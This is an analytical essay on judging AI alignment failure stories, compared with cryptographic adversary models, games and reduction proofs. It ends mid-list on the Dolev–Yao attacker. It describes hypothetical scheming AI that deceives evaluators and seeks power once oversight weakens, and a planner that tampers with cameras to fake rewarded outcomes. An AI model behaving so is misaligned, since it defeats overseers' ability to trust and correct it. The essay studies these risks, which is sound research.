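# Using explicit adversary models from security engineering to decide which AI failure scenarios count

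## What counts as a valid failure story in alignment research

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much of it is argument about more capable future systems, which nobody can test yet. One researcher proposes a method for training or supervising such a system, and another describes a sequence of events by which the method could lead to a bad outcome. That description is a failure story. Researchers disagree a good deal about which failure stories count against a proposal and which its author may dismiss as far-fetched.

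Cryptographers and security engineers have the same sort of dispute, and they handle it by writing down the rules beforehand in an adversary model, which states an attacker's goal, abilities, knowledge and resources. The designer of a system claims only that it is secure against that attacker. Any attack within the stated limits refutes the claim, while an attack that exceeds them does not, though it may be a good reason to write a different claim.

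Most arguments about alignment proposals don't use such a document. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives a typical example. Developers order AI agents to "prevent takeover" and let them do whatever they want. The agents learned to follow instructions in training, where they could do very little. In the failure story, they use their new freedom to replace humans with puppets that constantly tell them "good job". The essay grants that instruction following would have to carry over to a radically different situation, but says this is at least plausible with today's ordinary training methods.

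Both sides could be right, because it may be plausible both that the agents build the puppets and that they don't. They have not agreed on whether one coherent failure story is enough to reject the method or whether the critic must also show that the failure is likely.

Evidence from existing models doesn't settle the question either, because people disagree about which stories the evidence contradicts. For example, *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* rejects the "classic story", in which training pressure on an imperfect measure of success leaves an AI valuing things that humans don't, because the models its author observes are "really nice and somewhat naive" even as developers increase the pressure. That is a fair objection to a story in which bad values show early, but a much weaker one if the AI conceals them. Such disagreements help explain why expert opinion remains so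 scattered. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* traces much of the spread to disagreement over how difficult the problem is.

The failure stories that cause the most trouble are about concealment. A misaligned model is an AI model that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and scheming is when such a model deliberately hides its goals in order to pursue them later. Some misalignment is merely annoying. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses "egregiously misaligned" for the worst cases, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. In a 2021 interview for AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, he guessed that the possibility of failing at alignment makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, and that a complete failure would destroy nearly all of its value.

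Ajeya Cotra's story about a model called "Alex" shows what scheming would involve. As the *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises it, a company trains Alex on a wide range of tasks, and human evaluators reward it for being competent and for behaving safely as far as they can tell. Alex becomes a capable planner with long-term goals. It learns that it is a machine-learning model, and it learns how its developers trained it and how its evaluators think. It can now earn more reward by appearing aligned while deceiving them, so it behaves well while humans are in control. The company deploys many copies to automate research, and Alex seeks power when human control weakens.

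Cotra states the assumptions the story depends on: companies race ahead, this style of training scales far enough to produce an AI that can advance science, and the companies take only the most basic precautions against takeover. Critics therefore know which assumptions to challenge. The *Threat Model Literature Review* counts this clarity among the story's strengths. It also describes the assumptions as pessimistic but not implausible, though their plausibility is the point in dispute.

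### Two meanings of "threat model"

Alignment researchers call accounts like Cotra's "threat models". This is unfortunate, since security engineers had the phrase first and mean something else by it.

In alignment writing, a threat model is usually a story of how a risk plays out. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, wants the story to have two parts: a development model, which says how people come to build artificial general intelligence, and a risk model, which says how that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. Many well-known accounts have only a risk model. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, for example, breaks the danger into six claims, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones hold, and estimates about a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2070. The *Threat Model Literature Review* praises this breakdown because it lets people locate their disagreements, but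 criticises the report for not explaining how anyone comes to build the dangerous systems.

In security, a threat model describes an attacker and what the defender is protecting. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in spring 2021, Neel Nanda asked Christiano why people had written so few concrete threat models for AI catastrophe. Christiano replied that he thought of a threat model as a model of the whole space of threats, which people can make for themselves, and he used an example from computer security to distinguish it from a single threat. A threat is a particular team of hackers with a particular motive. A threat model describes attackers who may have one or two "zero days" (software flaws that the defenders don't know about), who want to knock a service offline or steal information, and who may have a collaborator inside the organisation, though not one with administrator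 privileges.

An adversary model lists what the attacker has without narrating an attack, so the defender must consider every attack those means permit, including ones nobody has thought of. Cotra's story describes one course of events. A method that prevents it may still fail in another way, and a critic who wants to show this has to write another story.

Christiano guessed that failure stories are scarce partly because anything concrete about the future is almost certainly wrong in its details, and a reader with the right background will spot the mistake and may count it against the author's whole view. Vague stories avoid this problem but are hard to assess. The *Threat Model Literature Review* criticizes one of Christiano's own stories, in which influence-seeking AI systems fail in a cascade, for not saying which systems people had automated or how they go off the rails, which makes it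 hard to judge how likely the cascade is. Readers may reject a more detailed story over something inessential. The review warns that the technical specifics in a story by Richard Ngo may put off readers who find them implausible.

### Christiano's loop of algorithms and failure stories

Christiano's essay *My research methodology* (2021) describes how he uses failure stories to test alignment algorithms. He alternates between designing an algorithm that deals with every problem found so far, in enough detail to reason about, and trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces egregious misalignment. In Shah's summary, a story in which the resulting AI can't compete with less careful rivals also counts. If he finds such a story, Christiano goes back and changes the algorithm. He does all of this on paper, and the story may be quite exotic. Shah adds that the researcher needs an argument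 that no failure in the same class will happen, not just a patch for the one scenario.

One simple failure story involves an AI trained by human feedback, which sees the world through cameras and acts through motors. Its developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos would earn high ratings. Eventually the model becomes better than people at predicting the world, and some plans gain influence in ways that the model can predict but people can't see. The AI can use that influence to tamper with what the cameras show. Because the fake video looks better than anything the AI could achieve without tampering, the search selects a plan that fakes it.

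The story depends on a plan that humans can't understand, so no human can write the plan out. A commenter on the essay got around this by making the overseers less intelligent. In the commenter's version, goblins build an AI of human intelligence to assemble Ikea furniture, and they score the videos it predicts by how much finished furniture they can see. Goblins lose track of objects that go out of sight. The AI switches off the cameras, drags in furniture from the office next door and collects the points. The goblins conclude that their machine makes furniture by magic and that the office next door has a mysterious problem with disappearing furniture. This version shows that someone could fill in the story's missing step, but it isn't evidence that a real AI would do this.

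The fix is to give human raters AI assistants that point out consequences of a plan that people would miss. Christiano's version, iterated amplification, aims to provide feedback from a source smarter than the system in training. Inaccessible information is a problem for this approach. In Shah's example, a model learns a language just from reading a large body of text, and seeks power whenever it works in that language. Overseers who can't find the knowledge the model absorbed may be unable to detect the power-seeking.

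Imitative generalization is the answer to that story. It aims to use machine learning to produce a description of the facts behind the data that human overseers can use, so that they benefit from the patterns that neural networks are good at finding. When Christiano worked through his first failure story for this proposal, he found it inconsistent and revised it into a consistent one. Shah summarises the remaining worry as being that the description may include low-level facts that help with prediction but leave out the high-level facts that connect them to anything people care about. An overseer could then have a lot of accurate information and still not know whether the plan was a disaster.

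Failure stories can be rejected, and Christiano described how in an exchange with Shah. A story is plausible if there is a plausible way to fill in all of its details. He starts with the trivial story, "the algorithm didn't work and then something bad happened", and makes it more concrete. Usually he first asks what sort of model the training produced, since it has to do well on the training data and then turn deadly in new circumstances. Then he looks for problems with the story. For example, a harmless model might do even better on the training data or be easier for the training process to find, which would cast doubt on the claim that training produced the deadly one. If the details contradict each other or something he knows about the world, he tries another version. If the story still holds together with a fair amount of detail, he accepts it and looks for a new algorithm or a new assumption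 that would rule it out.

Christiano also requires the story to end in egregious misalignment, such as an AI that deceives its makers and fights correction. He considers this so unlike what anyone wanted that a good design should exclude it however the empirical facts turn out. He compares it to a malicious file that starts recording the user's keystrokes when unzipped, which properly written software should prevent whatever is true about compression. One commenter on the essay found it bizarre to call egregious misalignment strange, arguing that strong optimisation for almost any goal would lead to it. Christiano reworded the passage and accepted that such misalignment is in some sense the default without extensive countermeasures, but he denied that it must therefore be the default result of people's actual attempts to build useful AI.

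He put the chance of finding an alignment strategy that survives this treatment at 25 to 50 percent. A strategy survives if he and others can't come up with a plausible story of egregious misalignment. Such a story could still exist, as a commenter rightly pointed out.

### How plausible is plausible enough?

Another commenter tried to place Christiano's standard among its neighbours and came up with five grades, each more demanding than the last:

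1. Naive alignment. The researchers are satisfied once they can tell a story about how the method works.
2. Typical-case alignment. They have tried hard to think of failures, and failure still doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
3. Worst-case alignment. They have tried hard and can't think of any plausible failure.
4. Ordinary paranoia. They can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
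5. Security mindset. On top of that, they can write out an argument that the method won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter expected many AI companies to stop at the first grade and the better ones at the second, and thought Christiano was working at the third. The names of the last two grades come from computer security by way of Eliezer Yudkowsky. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* describes his view that ordinary paranoia is not enough to keep a system secure and that deeper skills are needed.

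The commenter then asked what "plausible" means, since a loose definition turns worst-case alignment into ordinary paranoia and a strict one turns it into typical-case alignment. Christiano didn't think the line needed to be firm. He saw plausibility as a spectrum and thought the researcher could keep going until the best remaining failure story is obviously and completely implausible. He regarded the fifth grade as the same method with a more distant stopping point. After failing for a while to find a story, the researcher can start asking why stories seem impossible and try to prove that there can't be one.

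Shah raised the same issue in practical terms, asking how one can tell when a failure story is compelling enough to abandon the current algorithm. He remembered that people had objected to iterated amplification years earlier, using the example of overseers who know only one of the two languages in a translation task. He thought the later argument about inaccessible information was a clearer and more general statement of the same objection, so he asked what had changed. Christiano answered, "I feel like a story is basically plausible until proven implausible". This sets a low bar for the critic and puts the burden of proof on whoever defends the algorithm.

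A counterexample settles less than one might hope, as Christiano's own history shows. He recalled discussing the translation example at a workshop in, he thought, 2016. Until mid-2017 he still thought that something like iterated amplification might work without too many big changes, and by early 2018 he had decided that it needed more fundamental ingredients. Some of the delay came from his move to applied work. He also says that he could always tell some story of how the method might fail, and that the open question was how much of the method would have to change. But in those years, he says, it was less clear to him what an algorithm had to do to be safe. Without a clear standard for safety, a person can have the right counterexample and not know how much it matters.

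Shah tested Christiano's rule with a story that used letters in place of details. Developers train a model M to do a task X with an algorithm A, but fail to consider some circumstance C. The model learns a heuristic H that works in every circumstance they did consider and fails in C. Then C happens. Shah couldn't usually say what the letters stood for, and he didn't claim that the story was probable. Yet it seemed to him to meet Christiano's test, because there is surely some way to fill in the details that fits everything we know. If the story is admissible, it counts against every algorithm anyone proposes, so the search for an algorithm without a failure story never ends.

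Christiano said that this was basically where he starts. He then asks what about H and C makes the AI kill people. A complete answer would specify a model with perhaps a billion parameters, so he pushes on the details a limited number of times and then has to admit that the story seems plausible enough. He agreed that this involves discretion. Shah replied that they didn't really disagree, but that he couldn't reproduce Christiano's intuitions about when to stop. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, a later guide to this style of work, makes the similar criticism that Christiano's essay gives the high-level loop but lacks detail.

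This seriously limits the rule as a method of settling disputes. Two researchers who both accept it can still disagree about whether Shah's story counts, and the only way to proceed under the rule is to add more detail. Christiano may well have good judgment about failure stories, and the loop clearly helped him find problems in his own proposals.

### The comparison with early cryptography

Christiano anticipated some of this criticism and cited cryptography as a precedent. He wrote that, at the beginning of modern cryptography, one could have described the method as telling a story about how someone learns something about your secret. These stories only gradually turned into formal definitions such as semantic security, which specifies what it means for an encrypted message to reveal nothing about its contents. The inventors of zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a person that a statement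 is true without revealing anything else, also worked with intuitive notions of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define them formally. Cryptographers still go back to informal stories when they need a new definition.

On this view, alignment is just at an early stage. Christiano conceded that most of theoretical computer science gets through this stage quickly, but he thought this was partly a matter of taste, because theorists have grown unwilling to work on problems that are hard to formalise. He added that very few people take his approach to alignment, so it isn't clear that the field has taken unusually long.

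Stories about AI failure can't be made as precise as the counterexamples theorists use against algorithms. A theorist trying to break an algorithm for graphs (networks of points and connecting lines) might start with a vague hard case, such as two dense clusters with only two links between them. If anyone doubts the case, the theorist can list every point and link. Christiano wrote that "you can never make a story about the world fully precise", because too much is happening, and he accepted that the theorist's sense of what counts as a hard case is better grounded for that reason. He still thought the difference was usually one of degree. Theorists seldom write out the whole graph, and some of his own stories can be quite precise. For a toy scenario, he might specify the formal language in which a model reasons, the order in which it searches for proofs, and why this leads to misalignment.

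Wei Dai, another commenter, drew the opposite lesson from the precedent. Cryptography had made him a lot more pessimistic about alignment, and he asked why it hadn't done the same for Christiano. Christiano replied that he doubted the analogy, since alignment seemed to him to be more about not creating an adversary than about holding one off. He also didn't think that experts expect security proofs to cover every attack. He expected that a layperson with a background in theory could quickly describe attacks that the proof doesn't exclude for almost any practical system claimed to be provably secure. His example was SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers. He guessed that people already knew of a material weakness in its security proof or could find one with moderate effort.

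If he is right, cryptographers always had to worry about attacks that their formal definitions left out. But because a definition specifies what an attacker must accomplish to win, two cryptographers who disagree about whether an attack matters can still agree on whether it breaks the claim. Shah and Christiano had no such definition when they argued about M, A, C and H. Can anyone specify what a misaligned AI must accomplish to win, precisely enough that even a person who dislikes the answer would have to accept it?

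## Defining what the attacker must achieve

Cryptographers had the same trouble with the phrase "the secret leaks", which they all understood but could not test. For a long time they worked without a definition. Someone proposed a scheme, others attacked it, and the designer fixed whatever they broke. In *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, Rogaway (2016) recalls a late example from when he went to work at IBM, where people kept asking about Kerberos, a system from MIT that lets computers on a network prove their identity and agree on keys. One of the papers he found about it was a play in which Athena, a system developer, designs a protocol, and Euripides, a good-natured adversary, finds a hole in it and sends her back to work. This repeats over many scenes until Euripides has no more complaints, and the resulting protocol is Kerberos.

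Euripides stops when he runs out of objections, and Christiano stops looking for failure stories at roughly the same point. Rogaway thought cryptographers had learned to avoid exactly this. He and his colleague Mihir Bellare read every paper on Kerberos they could find, and none came close to defining the goal.

The alternative dates from 1982. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali first defined what encryption should achieve. They then gave a scheme and proved that it met the definition, assuming that a certain problem in number theory is hard.

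### Semantic security

Leaks are hard to define because simple definitions of security can allow schemes that reveal messages. *Definitions!*, a set of lecture slides by Albrecht, gives the example of a scheme that returns every message unchanged. This scheme would count as secure if the definition only required that nobody can work out the key from the ciphertexts (the encrypted messages), because it never uses the key. Requiring that nobody can recover the whole message is also too weak, because a scheme could still encrypt the first half of the message and send the second half unencrypted.

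Much smaller leaks can matter too. Bellare and Rogaway, in the textbook chapter *Symmetric Encryption*, imagine a customer who sends a broker one bit for each stock, 1 for buy and 0 for sell. An attacker who learns only the first bit knows whether the customer is buying or selling the first stock, and one who learns only the sum of the bits knows how many stocks the customer is buying. But the designer can't require that the attacker know nothing about the message, because attackers often know something beforehand, for example that the message is an English word or that a data packet starts with a standard header.

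Goldwasser and Micali defined an encryption scheme as semantically secure if anything an attacker can efficiently compute about the message with the ciphertext can also be efficiently computed without it. Knowing that a letter in English contains the word "the" doesn't count as a break, because the attacker could know that without seeing the ciphertext.

The blog essay *Psst—It's The Definition* (2013) describes the crucial step as giving up the question of what a secret is and asking whether the ciphertext gives anyone the power to do something new. Formally, let x be a message from some distribution, y its encryption, and P any easily computed property, such as the sum of the bits. For every efficient algorithm A that sees y, there has to be an efficient algorithm A′ that sees only the message length n and does almost as well:

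|Pr[A(n, y) = P(x)] − Pr[A′(n) = P(x)]| < ε

Here ε is negligible, which means that as n grows it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n.

This captures the idea, but a designer would have to prove it for every property and every distribution of messages. Goldwasser and Micali also gave a second definition, based on a guessing game, that is much easier to use, and proved the two equivalent. One direction is easy to follow. If nobody can tell the encryption of one message from that of another, the real ciphertext is no more useful to an attacker than the encryption of a meaningless string of the same length. A′ can make up a key, encrypt such a string and run A on the result.

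### The chosen-plaintext game

The game has two players, an attacker and a challenger who stands in for the honest users. The original version was for public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt. When the users share a secret key, an attacker can't produce ciphertexts without help. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, therefore added an encryption oracle, a service that encrypts whatever the attacker sends it. One version of the game goes like this:

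1. The challenger picks a random secret key and tosses a coin to get a secret bit b.
2. The attacker may send messages to the oracle, which returns each one encrypted under the secret key. It can choose each message after seeing the earlier answers.
3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, L and R.
4. The challenger encrypts L if b is 0 and R if b is 1, and hands over the ciphertext.
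5. The attacker may go on using the oracle, and may even ask it to encrypt L and R.
6. The attacker guesses b.

The attacker's advantage is how much better it does than blind guessing:

advantage = 2·Pr[correct guess] − 1

An attacker who guesses by tossing a coin has advantage 0, one who is right three times in four has 1/2, and one who is always right has 1. An attacker with a negative advantage can make it positive by reversing its answers. Many papers write the same quantity as a difference, Pr[guess 1 when b = 1] − Pr[guess 1 when b = 0]. Albrecht uses the distance between Pr[correct guess] and 1/2, which is half as large, so anyone comparing figures has to check which definition each paper uses.

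The attacker writes both messages itself and has only one bit left to find out. Setting the attacker such a small task lets a single game cover many kinds of leak. If a scheme reveals the first bit of the broker's instructions, the attacker can pick two messages that differ in that bit, and if it reveals the sum, the attacker can pick two with different sums. A scheme that withstands the game leaks neither, and its designer doesn't have to list the possible leaks in advance.

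Step 5 rules out any scheme that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. Against such a scheme, the attacker asks the oracle to encrypt L, compares the answer with the challenger's ciphertext and wins every time. Encryption therefore has to use fresh randomness or keep a counter. Bellare and Rogaway call this consequence dramatic because people used to think of encryption as a code, with one fixed ciphertext for each message.

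Traditionally, a scheme is secure only if every attacker whose running time is polynomial in the key length has a negligible advantage. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, prefers to calculate the advantage and let the scheme's user decide how much is too much. The user still has to make a judgment of degree, as with Christiano's description of plausibility as a spectrum, but can base it on a calculated number.

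### One scheme that loses and one that wears out

Both examples use a block cipher, a function that scrambles blocks of n bits using a secret key. No two blocks scramble to the same output under the same key, so anyone with the key can reverse it. The older standard, DES, has 64-bit blocks, and AES has 128-bit blocks.

The simplest way to encrypt a long message is to cut it into blocks and encrypt each one separately, which is called electronic codebook (ECB) mode. The attacker wins with one pair of messages, however good the block cipher is. It takes two different blocks, X and Y, and submits L = XX and R = XY. The challenger encrypted L if the two halves of the ciphertext match, and R if they differ. The attacker is always right, so its advantage is 2·1 − 1 = 1, even though it hasn't decrypted anything.

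Albrecht gives an example where this would matter. Bob asks Alice, unencrypted, whether she likes pizza, and she replies with an encrypted "YES!DEFINITELY!!". He then asks whether she wants to commit all the crimes, and an eavesdropper who sees the same ciphertext again can infer that she gave the same answer.

Cipher block chaining, or CBC, avoids this. The sender starts with a random block C[0] and mixes each message block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it:

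C[i] = E(C[i−1] ⊕ M[i])

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two blocks bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Identical message blocks now almost never produce identical ciphertext blocks.

Bellare and colleagues proved a limit on how well any attacker can do against CBC. If the attacker sees σ blocks of n bits each, then

advantage ≤ 2ε + (σ² − σ)/2^n

where ε is the best advantage that an attacker with similar resources can have in telling the block cipher from a random permutation, meaning a one-to-one scrambling of the blocks chosen at random. (They count bits instead of blocks, and their attacker may submit many pairs of messages, but a comparable limit holds for one pair.)

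If the block cipher is perfect (ε = 0) and the attacker sees 2^32 blocks, the limit on the attacker's advantage with 128-bit blocks is about 2^64/2^128, or 2^−64, which is negligible. With 64-bit blocks, the limit is 1 − 2^−32. An advantage can never exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing after about 34 gigabytes of traffic.

Losing the guarantee doesn't by itself imply an attack, but one exists here. The attacker submits two long random messages and waits for two ciphertext blocks to match. If C[i] = C[j], the inputs to the cipher must also have matched, so M[i] ⊕ M[j] = C[i−1] ⊕ C[j−1]. The attacker can see the right-hand side and check which of its two messages satisfies the equation. Among 2^32 blocks there are about 2^63 pairs, and each matches with probability about 2^−64, so the chance of at least one match is roughly 39 percent. Bellare and colleagues show more generally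 that their limit is the best possible up to a constant factor.

### Which failure stories the rules admit

Encryption normally doesn't hide how long a message is. Without the equal-length rule, an attacker could submit a short message and a long one and win against almost any practical scheme. But the rule also means that a scenario in which an eavesdropper learns something from a message's length doesn't count, however much harm it does. Rogaway describes this as a common pattern, in which a definition allows the leaks that no scheme can avoid and rules out any other significant leak. The textbook chapter *Cryptography* quotes a higher standard from Goldwasser and Micali in 1982, that "A good disguise should not reveal the person's height".

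When a program compresses messages before encrypting them, as in one of Albrecht's examples, the equal-length rule makes the same leak count as a break only if compression is considered part of the encryption scheme. A page of repeated letters compresses to almost nothing and a page of random letters compresses much less, so the length of the ciphertext depends on the message's content. Suppose an attacker submits those two pages. If compression is part of the scheme, the attacker has followed the rule and wins. If a separate program does the compressing, the scheme receives two messages of different lengths, which the rule forbids, even though an eavesdropper would learn the same thing.

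The chosen-ciphertext game allows a new class of attack by also giving the attacker a decryption oracle, which decrypts any ciphertext except the one from the challenger. The oracle represents an attacker's ability to send altered messages to the receiver and find out how they decrypt. An attacker can easily win this game against CBC. The receiver recovers the first message block by decrypting C[1] and XORing the result with C[0], so flipping a bit of C[0] flips the same bit of the message. The attacker flips one bit of C[0] in the challenger's ciphertext and sends the result to the oracle. Because the altered ciphertext differs from the challenger's, the oracle decrypts it and returns the secret message with one bit flipped. The attacker flips that bit back and sees either L or R.

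With 128-bit blocks, an attacker who sees 2^32 blocks has an advantage of at most about 2^−64 in one game and an advantage of 1 in the other. Whether CBC is secure therefore depends on the game. Bellare and colleagues note that simple attacks defeat all three modes they analysed once the attacker has a decryption oracle.

The oracle won't decrypt the challenger's own ciphertext, because otherwise the attacker could just ask for its decryption. Rogaway (2019), in *An Obsession with Definitions*, calls this a trivial win and found that such wins can be surprisingly hard to exclude. His example is onion encryption, in which a sender wraps a message in several layers and each server on the route removes one. An attacker could encrypt a message, pass it through every server in turn and check that it comes out unchanged. That shouldn't count, because the attacker has only used the network as its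 designers intended. But when Rogaway tried to write a rule against it, the rule got so complicated that it was hard to tell whether it was right.

He and Yusi Zhang proposed deriving these exclusions from the requirement that the scheme work. If every working scheme would have to give the same answer to a query, the oracle withholds that answer, because it can't reveal a fault specific to the scheme. This is a much more principled reason to dismiss an attack than a feeling that it is cheating.

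### Proof by reduction

So far the game only determines whether a given attack counts. Designers also want to know that no attack exists, so they use a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack on the scheme into a successful attack on one of its components.

Suppose an attacker A has some advantage against CBC in the chosen-plaintext game. We can use A to build a second attacker, B, which is given a sealed box and must decide whether it contains the block cipher with a secret key or a random permutation. B acts as A's challenger. It tosses a coin to set b and does all the CBC encryption A asks for, using the box as the block cipher. If A guesses b correctly, B answers "block cipher". Otherwise, it answers "random permutation".

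If the box contains the block cipher, A plays the real game and guesses right with probability (1 + advantage)/2. If the box contains a random permutation, A can exploit only chance matches between blocks, so it guesses right with probability at most (1 + δ)/2, where δ = (σ² − σ)/2^n. B's advantage is the difference between these two probabilities, so it is at least (advantage − δ)/2. Since B's advantage can't exceed ε, A's advantage is at most 2ε + δ, which is the limit for CBC.

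B doesn't depend on how A works. As long as A stays within the rules and the stated resources, the calculation is the same even if A uses a method that nobody will think of for another hundred years. Unlike Christiano's loop, a reduction doesn't require someone to imagine each failure before anyone can fix it.

The theorem assumes that the block cipher is hard to tell from a random permutation. Nobody has proved this for AES, and cryptographers believe it largely because capable people have tried to break AES and failed. Athena and Euripides are back to the same argument, but now only about one small component that many schemes share. The theorem also covers only attacks within the rules, and people have broken real systems by other means while the proofs remained correct.

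Definitions help attackers as well. In 2001 the US National Security Agency proposed dual counter mode, a scheme to keep messages private and detect forgeries, which it said had taken a year and a half to develop. Rogaway broke it almost immediately, as did several others. He says it took him less than a day in the 2004 paper, a couple of hours in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (2012), and minutes in the 2019 paper. Each time, he explains that he understood the definition of what such a scheme has to do and the designers apparently didn't.

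### Are definitions discovered or made?

Rogaway thinks that cryptographers construct their definitions to suit the needs of a community and could have constructed others, though a definition can start to look like a fact of mathematics after enough theorems. His best evidence is the 1997 definition of shared-key encryption that he wrote with Bellare and two colleagues, which made encryption random and concerned only with privacy. He says they didn't consciously choose either feature, because they saw no alternative. If someone had told him then about an encryption scheme that also detected forgeries, he might have advised them not to call it encryption.

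Users kept assuming that encryption protected them against forged messages, and programmers kept failing to supply good random numbers. Between 2000 and 2006, Rogaway and his colleagues worked out a different definition of shared-key encryption. It requires encryption to reject forgeries, and it uses a number that the user must never repeat, such as a counter, instead of randomness. Rogaway reports that this definition has replaced the conventional understanding of what shared-key encryption should do.

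Definitions also affect which problems researchers notice. The traditional approach describes what happens as keys get longer, but DES has a key of fixed length. As a student, Rogaway understood that theory didn't deal with such ciphers. Once he and Bellare began calculating the attacker's advantage for particular numbers of queries and blocks, they could prove theorems about the ciphers people were using. In Rogaway's account, the old approach had also encouraged theorists to ignore efficiency, and practitioners to ignore the theorists' work.

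Not everyone accepts that the definitions are inventions. Rogaway cites Oded Goldreich, who insists in an essay that cryptographic research is part of science. *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan, 1986) compares three very different definitions, two from Goldwasser and Micali and one from Andrew Yao. Suitable versions of all three turned out to be equivalent, which supports Goldreich because it suggests that the researchers may have discovered something rather than invented it. But the equivalence concerns what privacy is, and doesn't settle whether encryption should provide only privacy. On that question, Rogaway seems right that cryptographers had a choice and didn't see it.

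In 2004 Rogaway hoped to "infect" other areas of computer science with definitions, though he admitted he had no particular evidence that it would work. By 2012 he suspected that definitions could change other fields too. He later pointed out that cryptography is unusual because the people who write its definitions hardly ever do experiments. They argue about philosophy and taste, and judge a definition by how useful it proves. A definition of what a misaligned AI must achieve couldn't be written entirely this way, because it would have to fit how actual models behave.

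### Arguing about the rules instead

"Definitions can be wrong", Rogaway writes, and people who have a definition still argue, but about different things. In 1995 he and Bellare published a definition of secure key distribution in which the attacker picks a session and tries to tell its key from a random string. The rules required this test to be the attacker's last move. According to Rogaway, the cryptographer Charles Rackoff soon found an example showing that a protocol could meet the definition and still be unsafe for some applications that used the key. The rules did not allow the attack in the example, so it refuted no theorem, but it led Bellare and Rogaway to the faulty rule. They solved the problem by removing that rule.

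A bigger dispute was about encrypting data too long to hold in memory. In 2012 Fleischmann, Forler and Lucks proposed a definition for schemes that encrypt a message as it arrives, and by 2014 a dozen entries in a public competition claimed to meet it. Rogaway and three colleagues objected. If an attacker can put text of its choice in front of a secret and get the whole thing encrypted, a small number of queries can recover the secret, even when the scheme meets the definition. Rogaway allowed that perhaps no scheme of this kind can resist that attack, and he thought other faults were worse. For example, the definition tied the size of the message pieces to the scheme, although the user is the one who knows how much memory there is. Both sides could agree that the attack didn't violate the definition, but they disagreed about whether the definition gave users what they needed. The critics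 wrote a new one.

Such arguments can be hard to win because, as Rogaway says, it is difficult to speak out against a definition when many people have invested in work that depends on it. Still, changing the rules settles the status of a whole class of attacks at once, so researchers don't have to start again with each new scenario.

Shah's story about M, A, C and H rules out every alignment algorithm in much the same way that a natural-seeming definition of security rules out every hash function. A hash function turns a string of any length into a short digest, and users want it to be infeasible to find a collision, meaning two strings with the same digest. Collisions must exist, because there are more strings than digests. The definition calls a hash function secure if no efficient program outputs a collision. Every hash function fails this definition, because for each one there is a very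 short program with a collision already written into it, even though nobody knows which program that is.

The remedy in Rogaway's account is for the theorem to give an explicit procedure that turns an attack on a protocol into a collision, rather than rely on mere existence. Anyone who has the attack can then produce the collision. Alignment researchers could similarly reject any failure story whose details nobody can supply. That would rule out Shah's letters, but unfortunately it would also rule out Christiano's story about the faked camera images, which depends on a plan that humans can't understand.

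Cryptographers also have the advantage that the challenger chose the secret bit, so it always knows whether the attacker has won. A security game for a misaligned AI needs a substitute for that bit, a fact that the referee knows for certain and that decides the result. Such a fact is hard to provide because the worst failures are those in which the AI deceives the referee.

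## Listing what the attacker may do, know and spend

Both CBC games had the same winning condition, guessing a secret bit, but the attacker could reliably win only the one that gave it a decryption oracle. An adversary model therefore has to list what the attacker can do, what it knows and how much it can spend, as well as the winning condition.

*Adversary-Augmented Simulation to evaluate fairness on HyperLedger Fabric* (Mahe, Abdallah and colleagues, 2024) divides an adversary model into goals, assumptions and capabilities. Goals are what the attacker wants to bring about. Assumptions describe the attacker's surroundings and resources, such as whether it starts inside or outside the system. Capabilities are the actions it can take.

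Many published adversary models don't fully list what the attacker may do, know and spend. In *A Forensically Sound Adversary Model for Mobile Devices*, Do, Martini and Choo (2015) compared seven models under similar headings and judged that only three fully defined the attacker's capabilities. One of the other four, written for an Android security system, described a "strong" attacker able to "access sensitive data". That description is too vague to tell whether an attack that starts with a stolen password would count.

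Do and colleagues wrote their own model, in which the attacker is an investigator who physically holds a seized phone and collects evidence from it. The investigator has ten capabilities, including exploiting security flaws, injecting code and deleting data. But the evidence has to stand up in court, so in the strict version of the model the investigator can't alter it or run an exploit whose workings nobody can explain, although a thief with the same phone and skills could do both. A model's assumptions can matter as much as its list of capabilities.

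### What the attacker knows

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should still be safe after the enemy has captured the whole system. Cryptographers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle by assuming that the attacker knows the whole design and that only the key is secret.

One reason is that designs are hard to keep secret, because many people work on them and an attacker can often buy the product and take it apart. Another is that users can replace a leaked key quickly, whereas a leaked design may force them to replace every copy of the product. The encryption games follow this rule. The attacker who beats ECB knows that it encrypts each block separately, and the designer can't object that a real eavesdropper might not have known that.

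Some engineers don't trust keys to stay secret either. In *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*, Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues describe the attacker they had in mind for LOCKSS, a system that libraries use to preserve academic journals published on the web. They say it is "not a robust assumption" that an attacker can't get hold of the secrets in time to use them, because people choose bad passwords and insiders help attackers. They also cite a survey at a London station in which most commuters were supposedly willing to give away their passwords for a ballpoint pen. They advise working out, for each key in the system, what would happen if the attacker had it.

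### The Dolev–Yao attacker

The best-known list of powers comes from a 1983 paper by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao on protocols, the fixed exchanges of messages by which computers identify each other or agree on keys. Reaz and Wunder (2024), in *Formal Verification of Permission Voucher Protocol*, reduce the model to three assumptions:

- The attacker controls the network. It can read, block, replay and forge messages, and make them appear to come from anyone.
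- Any number of users can run the protocol any number of times, in different roles.
- The cryptography is perfect, so the attacker can read an encrypted message only if it has the key.

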